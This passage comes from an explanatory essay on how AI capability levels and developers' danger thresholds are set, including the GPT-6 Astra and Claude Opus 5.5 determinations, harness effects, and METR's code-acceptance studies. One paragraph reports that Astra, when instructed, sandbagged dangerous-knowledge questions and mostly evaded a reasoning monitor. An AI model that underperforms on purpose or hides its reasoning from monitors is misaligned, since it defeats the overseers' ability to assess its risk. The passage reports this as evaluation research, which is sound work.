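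Guessing probably accounts for part of this. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 29% on GPQA, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A weak model that keeps choosing the same option on an item will get 20 out of 20 if that option is right, while a stronger model may reason to a wrong answer.

Faulty answer keys account for some of the other flagged items. In one GSM8K problem, Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m., for a total of 1,800. The answer key gives 360, as if he had stopped at 11 a.m. The second-smallest Qwen3 model answered 360 in 19 of 20 attempts. The three largest models answered 1,800 every time and got no credit. Hu and colleagues describe one flagged item from each of the six benchmarks, and all six items had a fault in the question or the scoring. They chose these items as illustrations, so we can't tell what share of the flagged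 items are faulty.

The study also tests a slightly different assumption from the one behind levels. It compares several models on one item, whereas skipping the lower levels is justified only if a single model does better on easier items. The newspaper tasks in the 1992 literacy survey showed that two tasks can swap places in difficulty even when better readers do better on both. The study's models were fairly small, and Qwen3 ran with its reasoning mode off, so the percentages may differ for today's best systems.

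### Order among groups of tasks

Larger models can score higher on a group of tasks even when results on many of the individual items don't follow that order. Suppose a small model solves only item X, and a large model solves only items Y and Z. The large model has twice the score, although it fails an item that the small one solves.

Similarly, on GPQA, more than half of the items were out of order for the Qwen3 models, but the models' average scores rose with every increase in size, from 29% to 58%. Across the two Qwen families and six benchmarks, there are 60 comparisons between a model and the next larger one. The larger model had the higher average in 56 of them, tied in one and was behind by less than a point in three.

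This is a good defence of ordered levels, because a level descriptor covers a class of tasks and doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. ADeLe's curves also support this defence, since they show success falling as rated demand rises.

Mirzadeh and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they gave the same model easier and harder versions of problems by removing one condition or adding one or two. One problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The hardest version adds a third rate and a discount.

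| Model | One condition fewer | Standard | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.9% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

The order holds clearly for the two weaker models and roughly for GPT-4o. Difficulty makes almost no difference to o1-preview's scores. If the required success rate were 95%, o1-preview would pass the version with one extra condition and fail both easier versions, but its four scores are too close together for that difference to be meaningful. Its remaining errors seem to have little to do with the number of conditions in a problem.

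Whole groups of tasks can also be in the wrong order of difficulty for AI, if the tasks in a group share a feature that AI handles badly. Most people would presumably find a problem with an irrelevant detail easier than one with two extra conditions, because the detail adds nothing to the calculation. But GPT-4o solved only 63% of the problems with an irrelevant detail, compared with 88% of those with two extra conditions, and o1-preview solved 77% and 94%. If a scale put irrelevant details at level 1 and extra conditions at level 2, an evaluator who tested o1-preview only at level 2 would overestimate its performance at level 1.

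The safest course is to test the lower levels directly, using both the original items and altered versions of them. This matters most for work that people will give to an AI without checking the results, which is often work they consider easy.

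## Danger thresholds: when a developer or institute declares a level reached

On the scales described so far, evaluators give a system a level only when they have good evidence that it succeeds there. AI companies also use ordered levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they treat a model as having reached a dangerous level if they can't rule it out. They do this because people could die if a company underrates a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, whereas readers get only a slightly outdated picture if the OECD rates AI's language ability one level too low.

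Anthropic followed this rule in 2025. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model with ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them.

### The levels in three frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, which it applies to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and separate thresholds for AI that can do research. The two companies' levels for weapons are similar:

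| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known severe threats | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make known weapons | CB-2: could replace world-leading specialists in developing new weapons |

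*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background.

A model is at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" ("hardened" systems have extra protection against attack). The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

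The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which, without precautions, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind runs early warning tests to check whether a model is approaching one.

None of these definitions includes a required success rate. Words such as "significantly" and "many" also leave a lot to whoever applies them.

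### From test results to a decision

Nobody can safely test whether a model can help build a real weapon, so developers use substitutes. One is a rule-out test, a task that should be easier than the dangerous one. If the model does badly on it, evaluators infer that it can't do the dangerous one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. OpenAI had provisionally chosen a score of 0.60 as a sign of Critical ability, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. It also fell short on the other three tests for the Critical level in biology, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical in that area.

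For the High level, OpenAI compares the model with human experts on questions about laboratory work. These were Astra's results:

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge gained from practical experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
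| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column illustrates the reversed burden of proof. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success because the model may have known the answer, and someone might find a way to get it. Astra passed three of the four thresholds with this adjustment and would have passed only two without it.

The thresholds are rough. For three of the tests, OpenAI set the threshold at about the 80th percentile of expert scores, but only 12 experts took the last test, so its threshold was close to the third-best person's score. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may be saturated. It concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" be treated as High, and accepted that studies of people working in a laboratory might change this.

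Uplift trials give more direct evidence by comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Such a trial measures how much the model helps people rather than how much knowledge it has, but with groups this small, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance. The trial also graded written plans, and a good plan is much easier to produce than a working weapon.

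All these tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or more time might improve performance. Developers therefore work hard to elicit a model's best performance, and often test a "helpful-only" version that they have not trained to refuse.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. This doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in the real tests, but OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did, so a low score is weaker evidence of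 safety than it used to be.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decision on Astra's cyber capabilities took just under four weeks:

1. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.
2. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still described the evidence as preliminary and said that Astra "may meet" the threshold.
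3. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it now believed that Astra met the threshold.
4. On 3 September, it released Astra as its first Critical model, as its *Safety overview* (2026) explains.

OpenAI acted before step 3. On 7 August, it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it had begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. By 1 September, it had evidence that the model could do what the threshold describes, and no longer had to assume so as a precaution.

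The benchmarks were not enough to establish this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws, but the threshold concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI also suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws during it.

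The decisive evidence seems to have come from tests on real software, because these match the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI asked Astra to break into two hardened targets in a laboratory, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours and the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its work to that release, which took another 12 hours.

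OpenAI still had to make several judgements to get from these results to the Critical level:

- **How many systems are "many"?** OpenAI describes two successful attacks in its own expert-led tests. An outside company, Irregular, found further flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.
- **What counts as "hardened"?** Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges.
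- **What counts as human intervention?** The experts gave Astra a second instruction in the browser test. The threshold says "without human intervention", but OpenAI's summary of the finding says "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to meet.

OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical is reasonable, although a strict reader could have used Irregular's results to argue that it was still below that level. A model that can break into a hardened browser largely by itself is dangerous even if it can't break into better-protected targets. The decision also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so OpenAI had little obvious reason to exaggerate the model's capabilities.

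### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises how it assigned the model a level for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic assumed that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1. Its main evidence was that the model was broadly as capable as earlier models it had already "conservatively" treated as CB-1, so it treated Opus 5.5 the same way and added filters that block dangerous requests in real time. Nobody had proved that the earlier models had reached CB-1 either. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released earlier that month, it said it was difficult to be fully confident that any model had passed this threshold.

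For CB-2, Anthropic reasoned in three steps:

1. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across the tests for new weapons.
2. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 because of particular weaknesses, such as a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement.
3. Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on those weaknesses.

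The red teaming decided whether Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2. The specialists found that the model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. Anthropic concluded that it could not replace scarce human experts, which a model at CB-2 must be able to do.

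No test score could have settled this, because someone had to judge how bad the weaknesses were. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more numerical. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85% on a test made from engineering problems the staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. The 85% figure is also a judgement, but Anthropic can apply it to the next model without asking a panel.

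MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the earlier CB-2 decision relied heavily on tests that people have to run. Anthropic then used Mythos 5.1 as the comparison for Opus 5.5. It later reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 must be below CB-2 because it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. In October 2026 it reached the same conclusion about the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, using only automated tests. If the experts were wrong about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may have repeated their mistake in its decisions on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

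The wording of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the policy, reports that the threshold used to focus on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires that a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because helping a team of experts is easier than replacing them. The difference matters for Mythos 5. According to *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card from June 2026, the company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but judged it below CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

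### When occasional success is enough

A system that succeeds three times in ten would be useless for most unsupervised work but could still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It reported that a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and later reported 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time, so the results provide little evidence of improvement.

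The table shows what different success rates within these ranges would mean for an attacker who needs one success in five attempts and for an employer who needs five out of five. It assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 88% | almost 100% | 53% |

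Even at 7%, the bottom of the first range, the attacker has a 30% chance, and even at 88%, the top of the second, the employer would be disappointed almost half the time. Ten attempts can be enough to cause alarm but far too few to support a claim of reliability.

OpenAI's tests also measure whether a model can succeed rather than how reliably it does. On ExploitBench, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts fully exploits it. A model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would get full credit for about 99% of the flaws, so Astra's perfect score doesn't mean it succeeds every time. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The 9 out of 10 (a form of pass@k) is more relevant to danger, while the 59% is closer to what an employer would want to know.

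Ruling out danger takes much more testing than finding it. One success proves that success is possible, but after ten failures in ten attempts, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row, as with the clean runs discussed earlier, and even then an attacker with a better harness might succeed more often. This is one reason developers so often say they "cannot rule out" a level.

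Reliability can still matter for danger. An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked and try again if it hasn't, although failed attempts may alert the defenders. A new biological weapon would take a long research project, and an unnoticed mistake could ruin it. That is why Anthropic gave weight to errors that went unnoticed when users lacked expertise. Opus 5.5 would not be a substitute for an expert if its users can't tell which of its ideas are wrong, even if some of them are brilliant.

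### Vague levels, and who decides

Critics object that developers' levels have become too vague to constrain them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, written after Anthropic released that model in February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision to use ASL-3 safeguards but thought that the process behind it was "breaking down" and could not be relied on to give the right answer for Opus 5. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, says that the version of the company's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk. It adds that the conclusion about Mythos Preview involved judgement calls because the model had saturated many of the tests.

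Another criticism is that missing evidence can favour the developer. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that gaps in measurement bias decisions towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would encourage caution. This criticism applies more to CB-2 than to CB-1. When Anthropic is unsure about CB-1, it assumes that the model has reached the level. For CB-2, it relied on the weaknesses experts found, and a different group of experts might have got better work from the model. Anthropic limits access to some of Opus 5.5's biology abilities anyway, which reduces the harm a mistake could cause. But if the safeguards don't depend on the level, outsiders can learn less from the level about why the company chose them.

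Developers answer that the purpose of these levels is precaution. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for spotting new capabilities and planning what to do as they emerge. A company that waited for proof would put its safeguards in place too late. The Astra case supports this, because the strong evidence arrived more than three weeks after the first precautions.

This is a good defence of acting under uncertainty, but the practice makes models harder to compare. Anthropic treats both Opus 5.5 and the much less capable Haiku 5.5 as CB-1, so the label is a poor guide to how much help either would give.

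Precaution also doesn't settle who should decide. Outside testers such as Irregular contributed evidence on Astra, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made the recommendation on Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided they were sufficient for release. Anthropic likewise chose the wording of CB-2, changed it, and judged its own models against it. An independent panel with access to the full test results would face the same uncertainty without having a product to release.

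## The best results overall and the limits of one system

The OECD's scales rate the general state of the art in AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic assign danger levels to particular models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The OECD warns that any specific system may lack some aspects of a capability, so anyone using a rating of 3 to choose a product also needs to find out how far that product falls short of the state of the art.

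### How AI can reach a level that no system has reached

In an earlier example, Systems C and D together put AI at level 4, although neither system reached it alone. The more requirements a level has, the more the rating for AI as a whole differs from the rating for one system.

The table assumes that there are ten systems, and that each has an independent 50% chance of meeting each requirement.

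| Number of requirements | Chance that every requirement has some system that meets it | Chance that one system meets them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 27% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 1% |

Real systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the difference is usually smaller than this. But while detail makes a level descriptor easier to test, it also makes any single system less likely to have everything the descriptor lists.

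Picking the best result also biases the estimate upward. If 20 systems would each solve 70% of tasks in the long run and all take a test of 100 tasks, the top scorer will typically get about 79% by luck. Reporting that score as the state of the art overstates what any of the 20 can do. Testing the top scorer again on new tasks would correct this.

The OECD doesn't seem to combine systems within a single scale. For example, it kept vision at level 3 because no single system was reliable enough for level 4. But across the nine scales, its ratings are for very different machines.

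### AlphaZero and the robot dog

The OECD bases its level 3 rating for creativity on AlphaZero, the game-playing program, but considers language models typical level 2 systems. It reasons that language models work from probabilities learned from human writing, so their output is often useful and occasionally novel but can't differ substantially from what people already know. AlphaZero can't write, so a publisher who reads that AI is at level 3 for creativity and then subscribes to a chatbot gets a level 2 system.

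The OECD's reason for putting language models at level 2 has aged badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. A new panel might well move language models up. But the 2024 ratings are still a good illustration of how one type of system can differ from the state of the art:

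| Ability | State of the art | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 1 |

The last rating for language models comes from the OECD team's article mentioned earlier, and the others come from the OECD's overview. A job that needed exactly the state-of-the-art level on all six scales would have a gap of zero for AI in general and 2 for a language model. That difference is large for this index, on which office and administrative work has a gap of 0.8.

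Two systems at the same level can also have very different abilities. The OECD puts both GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has a strong social memory, but it has no body or sense of identity and perceives little of the people it talks to. AIBO has a body, basic perception and a basic identity, but is much worse than GPT-4o at solving problems. The level 2 descriptor includes expressing emotions through simple movements, which GPT-4o can't do, and recalling past events, which is its main strength. A care home therefore couldn't use the level to choose between a companion to discuss residents' memories with them and a robot pet.

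### What separates a product from the state of the art

AlphaZero and GPT-4o have different basic designs, or architectures. Products built around similar language models can also fall far short of the best results, for more ordinary reasons.

One reason is size, which usually affects price. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, so a company that saves money with a small model will probably get one that knows less. The savings can be large. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A task with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost $0.45. An insurer with a million such tasks a year would pay $450,000, and might prefer a cheaper model to which the state-of-the-art rating doesn't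 apply.

The harness can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the system has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between requests | Notes it chooses to carry forward | Its earlier reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, with long conversations condensed |
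| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the test | $26,000 | $19,000 |

If the cut score for a level were 80%, Astra would reach the level in one harness and fall far short in the other. The better result also cost less, probably because the model didn't have to work things out again. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster.

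The harness made more difference in this test than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness.

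Which score to use depends on the question. TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the second figure came from the standard harness. Someone who wants to know how much the model improved should compare 62.7% with 7.8%. A customer who will use OpenAI's adapter may find 99.9% more informative, and one who plans to build Astra into their own software can't count on either figure. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. His statement is about the model, but whether a user gets that performance also depends on the harness.

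A harness that suits one model may not suit another. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works with models from different companies. They switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 after finding that Codex could not use the harness effectively. Reasoning settings made a clear difference here, unlike in the ARC-AGI-3 adapter. Without reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers that the researchers thought were too poor to send out for review.

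Two products that contain the same model can perform differently because of their safeguards. Suppose a developer sells one version to approved laboratories and another, with extra filters, to everyone else. If the first solves 90% of a set of chemistry problems and the filters block a fifth of the problems it could have solved, the second will solve 72%. The state of the art is then 90%, but most customers can only buy the version that scores 72%. Evaluators face the same restrictions. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the abilities of its Claude Fable 5 in advanced AI research. Access also depends on timing, since OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations before releasing it to its other paying customers.

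### Uneven profiles

Even in a fixed configuration, one model may be strong where another is weak. Zhou and colleagues used ADeLe to profile 15 models from three families. The models that reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, at learning new concepts and, to the researchers' surprise, at understanding other people's minds.

A state-of-the-art profile would take its knowledge score from a large model and might take its reasoning score from a different one. Suppose a large model has an ability of 4.5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, while a small reasoning model has 2.5 in knowledge and 4.5 in reasoning. Each model would probably fail a task that demands level 4 in both, because the large model is too weak in reasoning and the small one in knowledge, even though the profile's score of 4.5 in both makes the task look feasible.

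Average scores don't reveal such weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. We can't tell from that figure alone which problems the model will solve, even if we know that one is very easy and another very hard. The average is also a poor guide to the model's scores on other mathematics benchmarks.

### Matching profiles to jobs

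Prunty and colleagues tried to turn profiles of this kind into advice for employers. Their August 2026 study, which the consulting firm Accenture supported, had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote rubrics for 18 mental abilities, such as planning and working memory. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, used the rubrics to rate how much of each ability a benchmark item demands. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups, because many of them tended to occur together.
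2. They ran six AI models on 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks and estimated each model's ability in the eight groups.
3. They asked employees to pick the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, employees chose the five abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among them. After quality checks, 410 of the 539 responses remained.
4. They calculated a suitability score for each model and activity. On the logarithmic scale the study used, this is an average of the model's abilities, weighted by the employees' points.

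The six models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. They had similar strengths and weaknesses. Factual knowledge was strongest on average, at 5.6, followed by social understanding and language at about 4. Planning was much weaker, at 2.0, and keeping track of objects out of view was weakest, at 0.3.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable model for all 18 activities. Its biggest advantage was in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next-best model scored 2.37. The models differed much less in knowledge and language, so a general knowledge test would be of little help to an employer choosing a model for work that needs careful planning.

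The study can help decide which models to try first, but it can't show whether a model will succeed at a task. This is mainly because employees rated how important each ability is rather than how much of it the work demands. For example, language might get 40 of the 100 points both for answering routine emails and for drafting a treaty. If the other points were also split the same way, a model would get the same suitability score for both tasks, although drafting the treaty is much harder.

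Averaging also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose an activity depends equally on knowledge and planning. A model that scores 6 in knowledge and 0 in planning has a suitability of 3, and so does a model that scores 3 in both. If the work requires at least 2 in planning, the first model will fail. When the researchers changed the formula to give more weight to the weakest ability, the ranking of models stayed fairly stable. That makes the ranking more trustworthy, but the scores still aren't success rates.

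The researchers also tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had chosen. It recovered the shapes of the ability profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92 between the true and estimated values. But the simulation used the method's own assumptions about how tasks combine abilities, so this result is not evidence that real tasks combine them that way.

The benchmarks were mostly text, and the models had none of the tools or memory that companies usually add. For example, a harness that records what is going on in the background could make up for a model's poor tracking of hidden objects. A product might therefore have a much better profile than the model inside it.

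The researchers also applied the method to one company, using answers from 35 employees. Communication and research looked like the best opportunities for AI, while problem solving and computer use were important activities for which current AI was less suitable. This analysis used the average scores of the six models, which could understate what a particular model can do, whereas combining the best result on each ability could overstate it. Neither approach describes a model the company could buy, so it would need the scores of the one it planned to use.

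### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

A closer check is to give a system real work and have people judge whether the result is good enough to use. METR did this twice with software projects, first with its own staff as judges and then with people who run the projects.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. On average, the agent's code passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project as it was. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

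The staff estimated that the four submissions would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. The agent's work could have saved some time, but somebody would still have had to finish it. METR calls these estimates very rough. The sample is also very small. Even if half of all passing submissions were acceptable, a group of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

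METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was a later, larger study with better reviewers. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, who covered three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The solutions came from four Claude models and GPT-5.

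Maintainers sometimes disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR used that rate as its baseline. A model whose solutions they accepted 34% of the time would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

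Some of the rejected solutions broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written. The reasons varied by model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the benchmark's tests on nearly the same number of the 95 problems (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments from maintainers, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI solutions pass. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current systems. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but this largely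 disappeared when it looked only at models that were state of the art at release.

The study also provides evidence about OpenAI's finding that many SWE-bench Verified tests reject good solutions. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable solution to only one problem. OpenAI's audit had concentrated on problems its model often failed, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. With only 27 problems, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, slightly more than the 16% of the benchmark that OpenAI found to be flawed.

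### Competent engineering, rejected research

Success is much harder to define in research than in software, which has tests. Kirgis and colleagues studied research by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The answers weren't online, so the agents could not look them up.

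Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra credit for running experiments. One author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would:

| Criterion | Personalities | Changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

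The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faults on rented computers and produced complete papers, although the researchers had to repair a bug in the harness. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents' weak point was judgement. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

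Before the runs, the researchers surveyed 12 collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but it didn't. That mistake is a reason to be cautious about levels that rest on experts' general impressions.

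Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check whether the model or the harness caused the mistakes, they gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, though it found a real dataset to use.

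These results are evidence about two systems, but they don't settle what the best AI can do. A single success would prove that AI can produce research of this standard, but a failure doesn't rule out that a stronger model, such as an unrestricted Fable 5, would have succeeded. It would be more useful to rate a research assistant's engineering and judgement separately than to give it one level for "research".

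### Why rate the state of the art at all?

There are too many AI products for a public body to rate each one, even though product ratings, unlike ratings of the state of the art, would describe something a customer can buy. Ten models, each with three reasoning settings, two harnesses and two sets of safeguards, make 120 systems. Rating each system on nine scales would take 1,080 judgements, and many of them would be out of date within months.

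A rating of the state of the art also stays accurate for longer than a rating of a single product, because a product can get worse when its developer changes the model, the safeguards or the harness. If the OECD was right that AI had reached level 3 in language by November 2024, then "at least level 3" is still true, since later systems can't undo what an earlier one has shown to be possible.

Long-term planners need to know what AI can do at all. So does a regulator concerned about misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever system works.

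The OECD expects AI's abilities to keep advancing at different rates in different areas. Nine ratings show this unevenness much better than a single number would, even if they describe several different systems.

### What a buyer still has to test

A buyer can use a state-of-the-art rating to judge what may be possible and to check advertising. If AI is rated at level 3, it is reasonable to ask suppliers for a system that does level 3 work. If no system had got beyond level 2 when the rating was made, a supplier who claimed level 4 at that time needed very good evidence. A rating soon becomes unreliable for checking advertising, because a new system may pass the old limit at any time. The OECD's ratings from 2024 are still informative as a minimum for AI in general, but they are nearly useless as a maximum for products on sale in late 2026.

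Neither use shows that a particular product is good enough. To find that out, a hospital that wants AI to summarise patients' records, or a regulator who has to approve such a product, would need to do the following:

1. Record the exact model, harness, reasoning setting and safeguards, and test that combination.
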